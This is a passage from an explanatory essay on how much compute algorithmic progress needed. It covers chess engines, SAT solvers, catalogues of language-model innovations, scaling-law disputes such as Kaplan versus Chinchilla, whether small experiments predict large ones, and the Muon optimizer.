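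Out of 200 problems, the old solvers solved 53 on average on the old computer and 80 on the new one. The new solvers solved 94 on the old computer and 191 on the new one. Changing only the computer added 27 problems and changing only the solvers added 41, for a total of 68, but changing both added 138, so about half the gain depended on having both. The exact split depends on how hard the chosen problems were, but in SAT solving, as in chess, much of the better software needed better hardware to show its full value.

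### The 1995 championship

Christiano later used Hippke's measurements to estimate how much modern software or hardware would have helped a team at the 1995 world computer championship, which Fritz won. With Stockfish 8, the team could have won while spending about 50 times less on compute than the winner. With modern hardware and 1995 software, it could have won while spending well over 1,000 times less.

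A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, and a factor of 1,000 is about ten. By this measure, hardware had improved far more than software. But five or six doublings of computer speed took about a decade, much longer than the couple of years Don allowed the time traveller in 2008.

The comparison reverses for a team that wants to play at the level of 2015 instead of 1995, because faster hardware is then of little use without newer software. Rebel gained 274 points from a 200-fold increase in compute, or about 36 points per doubling. At that rate, it would need 26 more doublings, or a computer about 70 million times faster, to make up the 941 points to Stockfish 13. The true factor would be larger, because each doubling adds fewer points than the one before.

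Christiano noted that the saving would also look far larger if one started from Deep Blue instead of Fritz. Hippke's second experiment suggests that Stockfish 8 needs roughly 80,000 positions per move to play at Kasparov's level. At three minutes a move, Deep Blue examined about 36 billion, or about 450,000 times as many. The two programs use different amounts of computing per position, so this ratio isn't an exact measure of efficiency. But it helps explain why people who compare Stockfish with Deep Blue see a much larger overhang than people who compare it with home-computer programs from Deep Blue's time.

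### Ratings and computing power since 1957

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, approached the question through historical records instead of matches. They collected the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and the number of positions each examined per second. The line that fits these data best is

rating = 1,078 + 242 · log₁₀(positions per second).

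Ten times as much computing power therefore goes with 242 more rating points, and a hundred times as much with 484. Programmers had to multiply the computing power by the same factor for each equal gain in rating. Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern in Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration.

In chess, differences in computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in ratings. The remaining 12 percent may understate the contribution of better algorithms, because software and hardware improved over the same decades, so a program with more computing power usually had better methods too. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate for computing power implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use it.

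According to the historical formula, a 200-fold increase in speed should add about 557 points. In Hippke's experiment, Rebel gained only 274 with its software unchanged. Some of the difference may come from diminishing returns at high speeds, but much of it probably comes from new software that programmers wrote for the faster machines.

Thompson and colleagues also compared the changes from one program to the next, so that the result could not come merely from two trends rising together. In chess, the gain fell to 93 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, with a standard error of 55, and computing power explained only 3 percent of the variation. They note that the test is demanding, because programmers may need years to take full advantage of new hardware. Still, the result gives little support to the 88 percent figure.

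### The cost of finding the program

These experiments all measure running compute, not the experiment compute that programmers needed to develop the engines. Christiano tried to exclude part of that experiment compute by using Stockfish 8 in his comparison instead of a version with a neural network, which takes a lot of computing to train. But Stockfish 8 had already been through more than three years of testing on Fishtest, and its search rules and handwritten evaluation incorporate the results.

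By an early count, those tests had taken 600 years of processor time. One core of the server that Hippke rented searched about 1.5 million positions a second, about 240 times as many as the Pentium from 1995. Even allowing for the slower computers that many volunteers used, one Pentium would have needed on the order of 100,000 years to play the same games. Shorter games would have taken less time, but they would have been weaker evidence of how the engine plays with more time per move.

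Stockfish 1.0, released in 2008, gives some idea of what programmers could do before Fishtest. In EvilNalu's experiment, it played at about 2,850 while searching 1.8 million positions a second. Stockfish 17.1 reached about the same level while searching around 100 positions a second. It does more work on each position, but it is still far more efficient. The improvement came from new ideas, neural networks and millions of test games, and a match between the two versions can't show how much each of these factors contributed.

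## How much compute the innovations in language models needed, 2014 to 2026

Fishtest records every test game, so anyone can add up the computing used to improve Stockfish. AI companies publish no such record for language models. The closest substitute is a catalogue of innovations that Barnett published in July 2025. He started with two leading models whose developers had described their training in detail: Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He found 36 innovations used in their pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, he estimated the total number of operations needed to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. He also noted the speed of the hardware when the paper gave it.

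The table lists some of his estimates. The last column roughly converts them into time on eight H100s (the chip Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B) running at 35 percent of peak speed.

| Innovation | Year | Published experiments, in FLOP | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits rare words into pieces | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 1 hour |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 4 hours |
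| Rotary position embedding, a way to represent word order | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 10 hours |
| FlashAttention, which gets the same result faster by moving less data | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 3 days |
| Grouped-query attention, which saves memory when the model answers | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 8 days |
| DeepSeekMoE, a network that uses only some of its parts for each word | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 16 months |
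| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 4 years |

The total number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding the nine innovations that took a negligible number. The speed of the hardware grew 2.1 times a year. Each year a dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before, so researchers were also spending more. If both trends continue until 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about a thousand H100s.

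These trends show how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed, since a team with a thousand chips has little reason to design an experiment that can run on eight. Barnett found that researchers with faster hardware also reported more operations in their papers.

### What a cap would have allowed

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a legal limit on compute. About half would have been possible under a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half with no more than eight H100 chips. He concluded that such caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the training compute limit at around 10²¹ FLOP and adds that inspectors have no known way to find every group of eight such chips in the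 world.

Eighteen of the 36 innovations in Barnett's list took less than 10²¹ FLOP, and most of those are older ideas or faster ways to do the same calculation. Nine of the 18 took almost no computation. Excluding those nine, only nine of the remaining 27 innovations took less than 10²¹ FLOP. Every innovation from 2022 onwards that does more than speed up an existing calculation took over 10²¹ FLOP. The median for the eight innovations from 2024 is about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 3,000 times as much as the Transformer took but only about a three-hundredth of the compute that Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B.

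The result for eight chips is less reliable, because only 23 of the 36 entries include the speed of the hardware. The other 13 include nine of the eleven innovations that took the most operations, so the true share is probably below half. But most of the methods that the hardware cap would have ruled out spread training over many chips, so someone restricted to eight would have had little use for them.

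### What the catalogue leaves out

Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers. Researchers usually try many things that they never report, so his totals underestimate the compute they used. He doesn't know by how much, and suggests interviewing researchers to find out. The totals could still overestimate the compute they needed, because if their compute had been capped, they would probably have trained smaller models and stopped unpromising runs sooner.

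The catalogue also leaves out the earlier work that each innovation built on. The Transformer used layer normalisation, a 2016 method that keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range, but the 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP listed for the Transformer doesn't include the experiments behind that method. The figure therefore understates the compute that someone starting from nothing would have needed. This omission matters less for a small group today, which can read the earlier papers for free.

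Researchers often test an innovation at larger scale after the original paper, and leaving out these tests also makes the innovation seem to have needed less compute. The catalogue includes the compute for both the original experiments and later tests in one case, fill-in-the-middle, which trains a language model to complete a gap in a text. The original experiments in 2022 took 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. Before DeepSeek adopted the method, its researchers used another 8.6 × 10²² FLOP on their own tests.

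Closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't publish most of their methods. They have the most chips, so their unpublished innovations probably took more compute than those in the catalogue. The catalogue also excludes post-training, in which developers teach a trained model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Barnett thought that experiments on post-training might need less compute, but warned that this could change as companies spent more on it.

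Developers tend to cite their own work, which makes the estimates too high. Five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, and four of these took more than 8 × 10²² FLOP each. Yet DeepSeek was known for using compute economically. It trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, according to Josephson, less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. If the chips ran at 35 percent of peak speed, the training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The published experiments behind DeepSeek's five innovations took about 15 percent of that amount in total.

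If every innovation took ten times as much compute as its paper reported, 14 of the 36 would still have needed less than 10²¹ FLOP. If they took a hundred times as much, 11 would, though the Transformer would no longer be among them. Some innovations therefore need little compute even allowing for large omissions, but nearly all of those 11 are ways to speed up or organise a calculation.

### Sutskever's argument

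Ilya Sutskever helped create AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and now runs a smaller company, Safe Superintelligence. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a new period of research would still require enormous amounts of compute. Sutskever answered that research needs some compute, but it is "far from obvious" that it needs the largest amount anyone has.

Sutskever said that people in the 1990s had good ideas, but a lack of compute limited them to very small demonstrations, which convinced nobody. He argued that computers have since become so much faster that a researcher can prove an idea with a small share of the compute that exists. AlexNet took two graphics cards, and he said that no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64 chips of 2017, which he equated to about two chips of 2025. Barnett gives a lower figure, because the paper describes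 a single machine with eight chips. Sutskever accepted that more compute helps a company build the best system, especially when its competitors all use the same methods.

Patel objected that the Transformer did not become famous at once, and that researchers adopted it because it kept working as they tested it with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed, and Patel asked how a company with fifty ideas could tell which was the next Transformer without as much compute as its largest rivals.

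Sutskever replied that the difference in research compute was smaller than it looked. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion, while larger companies spent much of their money on serving customers and divided their research among many projects. He also thought that a company trying something really different wouldn't need the largest scale to prove it. He had an interest in this being true, and it doesn't follow from his examples, which show how much compute it took to introduce an idea. His company also has far more compute available than Byrnes's researchers with toy models and a gaming card, since $3 billion can pay for experiments thousands of times larger than those in the Transformer paper.

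### Where the gains came from

Barnett's catalogue counts every innovation once, whether it made training slightly more efficient or changed the whole field. Other researchers have tried to measure how much each one contributed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved every eight or nine months, which amounts to a 22,000-fold reduction over the whole period.

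Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the innovations responsible for that gain. Several of their figures changed when they revised their paper in November 2026. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure what it contributes. They replaced one part at a time of a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

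Most of the individual changes made little difference. Rotary position embedding reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44 compared with the original way of representing word order, and a newer function inside each unit reduced it by a factor of 1.17. AdamW, the method of adjusting weights that Karpathy also tried on the 1989 digit reader, reduced it by a factor of 1.67. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from steadying the signals before each layer instead of after it. Together, all the changes tested, including the replacement of the older LSTM network by the Transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Published estimates for three untested changes (better data, better ways of splitting text and networks that use only some of their parts) raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

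Their explanation is that the Transformer's gain grows with the amount of compute. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a scaling law to each. The reducible part of the error shrank in proportion to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer, where C is training compute. By the formula for the compute-equivalent gain, the advantage of the Transformer then grows as

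C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28,

so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The gain was 7.9 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 29 at about 10¹⁷. Extending the curves gives about 77 at the scale of 2017. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale of 2023, they put the gain from switching to an early Transformer at 352.

The other scale-dependent change was the move from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla scaling law, which better balanced the size of a model with the amount of text it learns from. This contributed a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023, and everything else in the reconstruction contributed a factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360.

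Gundlach and colleagues use logarithms to calculate each change's share of the total gain because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain (log 1,309 / log 3,360), and the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer alone accounts for 72 percent. The reconstructed gain is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate it was meant to explain.

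If this is right, much of the apparent progress from new discoveries came from an old one, the Transformer, becoming more valuable as models grew. Between 2017 and 2023 its advantage over the LSTM rose from about 77 to 352 because developers trained larger models, and it would have done so even if nobody had invented anything else. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger models of one modern type would seem to improve by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but would show no improvement compared with ordinary Transformers of the same date.

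### How far to trust the reconstruction

The models in the scaling experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. The largest LSTM runs used around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure of 352 comes from extending a curve by a factor of about 100,000. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses the first version of the paper, calls this kind of extrapolation heroic.

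Small errors in the slopes have large effects when the curves are extrapolated this far. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be 485 or 35,860, respectively. The first version extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP and found a gain of more than 20,000, which seemed to match the earlier estimate almost exactly. The newer result doesn't match as well, but neither comparison is strong evidence.

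The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers and far less time on large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the slope. They cite plain gradient descent, which most researchers considered much worse than newer methods for training Transformers until others found settings that nearly closed the gap.

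Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word, could change the result in the other direction. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this design halves the compute needed at every scale, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which its advantage grows with scale. Their estimates of the gain differ, with a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP in one and a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

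Better training data may account for much of the missing factor. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the publicly known training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the best-known public text collections of those years. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer methods by a factor of 3.7.

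One H100 could do the largest of these training runs in about eight hours, so a small group could have discovered that the newer data was better. But Patel and Han warn that careful selection of data may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well. They also think the main contribution of most research on model design was to make larger amounts of compute usable, so compute savings are the wrong measure of it. As models grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and chips spend too long waiting for data. A researcher with a few chips may never encounter these problems and so has no reason to solve them.

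### A method that looked useless in small models

Multi-query attention is a clear example of a method whose value depends on scale. When a Transformer writes text, it compares each new word with all the earlier ones. Several units called heads do this in parallel, and each head stores its own numbers for every earlier word. In 2019 Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, had all the heads share one set of numbers, so the chip reads far less data from memory for each new word.

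Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested multi-query attention and several other methods on small versions of GPT-2. In a model with about 50 million parameters, multi-query attention had a compute-equivalent gain of 0.673, meaning that training took about 50 percent more compute. With about 110 million parameters, the gain was 0.931, and training took only about 7 percent more. Someone who tested only the smaller model would have had good reason to reject the method, but several large language models later used it.

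Sanderson and colleagues tested only two model sizes and stopped training long before the models had finished improving. They also report that the larger model had a slightly lower error with multi-query attention than without it, which doesn't fit a gain below 1. The safest reading is that the method clearly hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one.

The benefit could be seen even at small scale. In Shazeer's 2019 trial on a small translation model, multi-query attention cut the time to produce each piece of a word from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, a twelvefold speedup, and the translations were about as good as before. Anyone who measured how fast the model wrote, instead of how much compute its training took, could see the speedup. But researchers had little reason to care, because small models already wrote quickly and fitted easily into memory.

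Sanderson and colleagues contrast such methods with "compute-independent" ones, which are supposed to help at every scale. Three of these together gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one. Because only two sizes were compared, the difference could be an accident of the setup. If it isn't, small trials can also make a method look better than it will be in a large model.

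### Cheap to invent, expensive to confirm

Barnett found that half of the innovations took little compute, while Gundlach and colleagues found that almost 90 percent of the reconstructed gain came from changes whose value grows with compute. Both findings can be true, though they seem to support opposite sides, because the Transformer belongs to both groups. Its inventors needed only eight chips, but its advantage over the LSTM became enormous only in models far larger than theirs.

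Josephson's conclusion that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop is too strong for the Transformer. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the modern Transformer was already 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about three seconds. A small trial was therefore enough to show that it was better, though not how much better it would become with more compute.

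The scale of a trial can still affect which method performs better. If the fitted curves held for even smaller models, the LSTM and the Transformer would perform equally well with about 10¹³ FLOP of training compute, and the LSTM would do better with less. The three-day training run for the 1989 digit reader used less than a hundredth of that compute. A researcher at that time who thought of the Transformer might have tested it properly and rejected it. By 2017, anyone with a graphics card could run a large enough test.

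Other methods may have their crossing point at 10²⁰ or 10²⁴ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse and large ones better. Nobody knows how many such algorithms there are, and nobody can count them from a catalogue of successful innovations, because researchers may have tried them on small models and dropped them.

More compute also makes a good method easier to recognise. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly built one would then beat the LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, instead of 1,000 for a well-built one, and no researcher could miss the improvement. In a small trial, a rough first version of a new idea can easily lose to an old method that others have tuned for years.

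Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could progress, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress did not slow when only a few companies could still afford the largest training runs. Josephson replies that the meaning of "small" has changed, since an experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small for a leading company but far more than most independent researchers can afford. The growth in compute in Barnett's catalogue fits this reply, though companies may also be using more compute simply because they have it.

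The same distinction explains why the two papers differ about limits on compute. Barnett expects a cap to leave researchers able to invent new methods, while Gundlach and colleagues expect it to slow progress substantially. A cap could do both, because researchers would still invent methods but would gain much less from them. Forethought uses the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues to estimate the gain from better algorithms between 2017 and 2025. It estimates a 21,400-fold gain with the actual growth in compute, but only a 155-fold gain if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, with most of the smaller gain coming from the Transformer.

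## What small experiments can and cannot show, 2020 to 2026

A cap on compute would do little to slow research if results from small models reliably predicted what works in large ones. Laboratories already depend on such predictions, because testing every idea in a full-size training run would take too much compute. To test an idea, a researcher typically trains small models of several sizes with and without it, fits a scaling law to each series and compares the two curves. If the new method looks better and seems likely to stay better as models grow, the researcher repeats the comparison with larger models, though few ideas get as far as the final model.

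The best-known failure of this approach misdirected the training of the largest language models for two years.

### The balance between model size and text

Anyone training a language model must divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. Text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND operations. On a fixed budget, doubling the model's size halves the amount of text it can be trained on.

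In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters to find the best way to divide compute between model size and training text. They estimated that, as compute (C) increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens only as C^0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text.

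Developers put this into practice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one of their methods, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets. At a given budget, a model that is too small can't make full use of the text, and one that is too large gets too little text, so the error is lowest at a size in between. The best size grew as C^0.49 and the best number of tokens as C^0.51, where C is compute, so the two should grow at about the same rate.

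Another of their methods shows where such an exponent comes from. They fitted the error with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E, as before, is the part of the error that can't be removed. On a fixed budget, a larger N reduces the second term but increases the third, because D has to shrink. The total is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Substituting D = C/6N gives a best size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which is C^0.5 if α and β are equal. The fitted values were 0.339 and 0.285, giving an exponent of 0.46.

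Gopher's training budget was about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. For that budget, Kaplan's formula gives a model with roughly 800 billion parameters, while the methods of Hoffmann and colleagues gave 40 to 70 billion. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher on the same budget, and it also beat a model with 530 billion parameters.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that this ratio gives the lowest error only for a fixed training budget. Developers now often train smaller models on more text because small models are cheaper to run. Llama 3.1-405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 39 per parameter.

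### Why the small models misled Kaplan

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how much training adjusts the model at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every model, so the rate had hardly begun to fall by the end of short runs.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced Kaplan's procedure and then corrected one feature after another, using over 900 training runs and models with 5 million to 901 million parameters.

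| Procedure | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure, reproduced | 0.835 |
| Also counting the compute used by the last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.602 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warmup | 0.497 |

The top figure is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw measurements gave 0.88. They lowered this to 0.73 with a rough correction for using too large a batch (the amount of text processed before each adjustment of the weights).

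The learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected, made little difference. The other three corrections mattered much more, and all addressed problems that are worst in small models. First, the compute count omitted the last layer, which turns the network's internal signals into a probability for every possible token. This missed about 10 percent of the compute in the larger models but about 90 percent in the smallest. Second, Kaplan's warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted 1.6 billion tokens. That was longer than the entire best training run for some small models. Third, the batches were so large that small models received only a few hundred weight updates.

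Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, used the same five tiny models, none with more than 4.6 million parameters, to get both Kaplan's and Chinchilla's answers for how the optimal model size grows with compute. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out those that convert tokens into numbers, as Kaplan had.

Experiments with small models could therefore have produced the right answer in 2020. Each of Porian's experiments took between 1.5 and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 15 to 30 hours on eight H100s. The corrected law, fitted at budgets of at most 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, predicted to within 15 percent the best model size for Chinchilla's budget, which was 23,000 times larger.

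However, Porian and colleagues knew which answer they were trying to explain, so they could tell when they had found enough of the mistakes. Kaplan and colleagues had no such check, and their curves looked smooth over many orders of magnitude. One possible warning sign was that, in Porian's experiments, only the fully tuned models had errors that followed a curve reliable enough to extend to larger compute budgets.

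### How many settings to try

In *Small-Scale Experiments* (August 2026, revised October 2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues examined how much tuning small models need. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, checked their choices on models with 67 million and 134 million, and kept models with 268 million for a final test.

At each model size, the researchers tried random combinations of seven settings, including the learning rate, batch size and warmup length. With 4 combinations per size, they could see no scaling law. With 16, they still couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clear, but its predictions for the larger models were imprecise. The predictions became accurate only with 256 combinations.

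Good settings are rarer in small models than in larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. The chance that at least one of four random combinations comes that close is therefore 28 percent at the smaller size and 73 percent at the larger. When a researcher tries only a few settings, the results depend mostly on luck, which can hide the trend from one size to the next. Trying 64 combinations raises the chance to over 99 percent even for the smallest models, but an accurate curve requires results closer to the best than 0.1 bits per character.

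Researchers can try hundreds of settings on small models because these models train so quickly. If the amount of text grows in proportion to the model, training compute grows with the square of the model's size. One run with a billion parameters then uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million. As with Stockfish's test games, researchers can learn more from many small trials than from a few large ones.

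Other choices made the law more precise but were not needed to see it. For example, lowering the learning rate at the end of training greatly reduced the errors in predicting the largest model. Lourie and colleagues compared six ways of counting parameters and found that all gave a reasonable law. This need not contradict Pearce and Song, because two ways of counting can both produce formulas that fit the errors well but imply different balances between model size and the amount of training text.

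### The test on normalization layers

Lourie and colleagues then applied their approach to a question that had taken researchers almost three years to settle. The original 2017 Transformer placed its normalization layers, which steady the signals, after each main step, while later designs placed them before it. An influential 2019 study mostly favoured the later design but found the original better for translation with plentiful data. A mathematical analysis in 2020 largely settled the debate in favour of the later design. In the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, switching to the later design brought the largest gain of any single replacement within the Transformer.

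Lourie and colleagues trained 1,151 models with the original placement and 384 with the later one, at 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters. The main runs took about 10²¹ FLOP in total, which eight H100s could do in about four days at 35 percent of peak speed. The later placement did better as models grew over the tested range, and good settings for it were much easier to find.

The predictions for larger models depended on how the curves were fitted. When each design had its own value of E, the original placement eventually overtook the later one, at sizes beyond those tested. When both designs shared one value of E, the later placement stayed ahead. Lourie and colleagues favoured the later placement because it did better where they had data and was easier to tune. That choice required judgement as well as measurements, and they made it when researchers already knew that the later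 placement was better. Someone in 2017 who trusted the first pair of curves would have chosen the wrong design.

### Why the curves fail far from the data

Lourie and colleagues tested how far such laws can be trusted by fitting several of them to independent samples of runs, all from models with at most 34 million parameters. The laws agreed closely near the data but diverged at larger scales, mainly because the estimates of E varied so much. As compute grows, the other terms in the formula shrink toward zero, so comparing two methods at very large scale amounts to comparing their estimates of E. Small models are too far from that limit to provide a good estimate of E.

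The laws did predict models of 268 million parameters well. Those models were eight times as large as the biggest ones used for fitting and took about 64 times as much compute. Llama 3.1-405B is about 12,000 times as large as the biggest models used for fitting. The law that Porian and colleagues fitted extended much further, but it predicted the best model size, which doesn't depend on E. Small trials can therefore show how to divide a budget well even when they can't show which of two methods will end up with the lower error.

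Questions about training data are even harder to answer. If two models have learned from the same text and have the same error, they usually do about equally well on tests of ability, even if their designs differ, so researchers can compare designs by error alone. They can't compare training texts this way, because a model trained on textbooks and one trained on forum posts may have the same error but different abilities.

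Researchers could compare test scores instead, but Lourie and colleagues cite their earlier finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks improve predictably with scale. This limitation is serious because Patel and Han found that newer data had reduced the compute needed by more than newer methods had.

### Muon, from a speed contest to very large models

The optimizer Muon began in small public trials and is now part of the training of several very large models. An optimizer is the rule that decides how to change each weight during training. AdamW, long the standard one, treats each weight separately, while Muon treats a whole table of weights together. Any table of proposed changes M can be written as

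M = U S Vᵀ,

where U and V describe a set of directions and S gives the strength of the change in each. A few directions usually dominate. Muon replaces M with U Vᵀ, which makes all the directions equally strong. It computes this approximately, with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

Keller Jordan and others developed the Muon optimizer in 2024 for a contest to train a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to a fixed error as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that the optimizer improved the speed record by a factor of 1.35. varunneal, a contestant, reports that the record fell from 45 minutes to about 2.2 minutes as competitors refined Muon and the rest of the training program.

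Jordan has said of new optimizers, "I only trust speedruns." A new optimizer often beats an old one in a research paper because its inventors tuned the old one badly. In a speedrun, competitors have a strong incentive to tune the old one well.

A 45-minute run on eight H100s takes roughly 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. In early 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot used Muon to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. Training Moonlight took about 10²³ FLOP, more than ten thousand times as much as the 45-minute run. Moonshot estimated from smaller experiments that Muon needed about half the compute of AdamW.

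Moonshot first had to fix two problems with Muon that *AdaMuon* (2025) describes. In long runs, the weights could grow too large for the chips' number format, so Moonshot's researchers added weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Muon also works only on tables, so developers had to use Adam, the method on which AdamW is based, for the remaining parameters, with a separate learning rate. The researchers multiplied Muon's changes by 0.2 times the square root of the table's longer side, which made them about as large as AdamW's and allowed one learning rate for both.

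Moonshot encountered another problem with Muon while developing Kimi K2, its model with a trillion parameters. According to the company's 2025 report, some of the numbers a Transformer uses to compare words grew so large that they threatened to make training unstable. Moonshot added a rule that scales down the responsible weights whenever this happens.

Muon also became harder to run on large models. Jordan reports on Muon's project page that it adds less than 3 percent to running time. But a large model's tables are divided among many chips, and Muon needs each table as a whole. *Dion* (2025) estimated that at the size of Llama 3.1-405B, the existing implementation would spend about 24 seconds per training step on the largest tables alone, while Meta's training run for that model took about seven seconds per step in total. *Dion3* (2026) reports that later methods of dividing the work make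 the extra time manageable in some settings but don't fully solve the problem.

Even so, the central idea carried over to large models. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 were all trained with Muon. The paper examined models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the quick approximation from the speed contest should remain accurate enough at much larger scales in all but the deepest layers. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 also kept Moonshot's adjustment almost unchanged, using 0.18 instead of 0.2.

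### A speedup that shrinks with size

Developers' use of Muon doesn't show how much compute it saves them. Kaiyue Wen, David Hall, Tengyu Ma and Percy Liang measured the savings more carefully in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). They compared ten optimizers, each tuned separately, on models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio of training text to parameters.

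Inventors of new optimizers had often reported speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that the best ones, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. The ranking of two optimizers could also reverse during a run, because some gain more than others when the learning rate falls near the end. A researcher who stops both runs early to save compute may pick the worse optimizer.

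Muon's advantage thus shrank as compute increased, whereas the Transformer's grew. If the decline continued, Muon would save almost no compute in training the largest models. This is hard to reconcile with Moonshot's estimate of a twofold saving, though the two groups used different models and settings, and either may have tuned one optimizer better than the other. Developers may also value Muon for other reasons, such as more stable training. A public comparison at the scale of Kimi K2 could resolve the disagreement, but would require training a very large model twice.

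### Seven hundred automated trials

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who had rebuilt the 1989 digit reader, automated the search for small improvements. In his program, *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), an AI agent changes the code that trains a small language model, runs it for five minutes on one chip and measures the error on new text. The agent keeps the change if the error falls, discards it otherwise, and tries again. It can run about 12 trials an hour.

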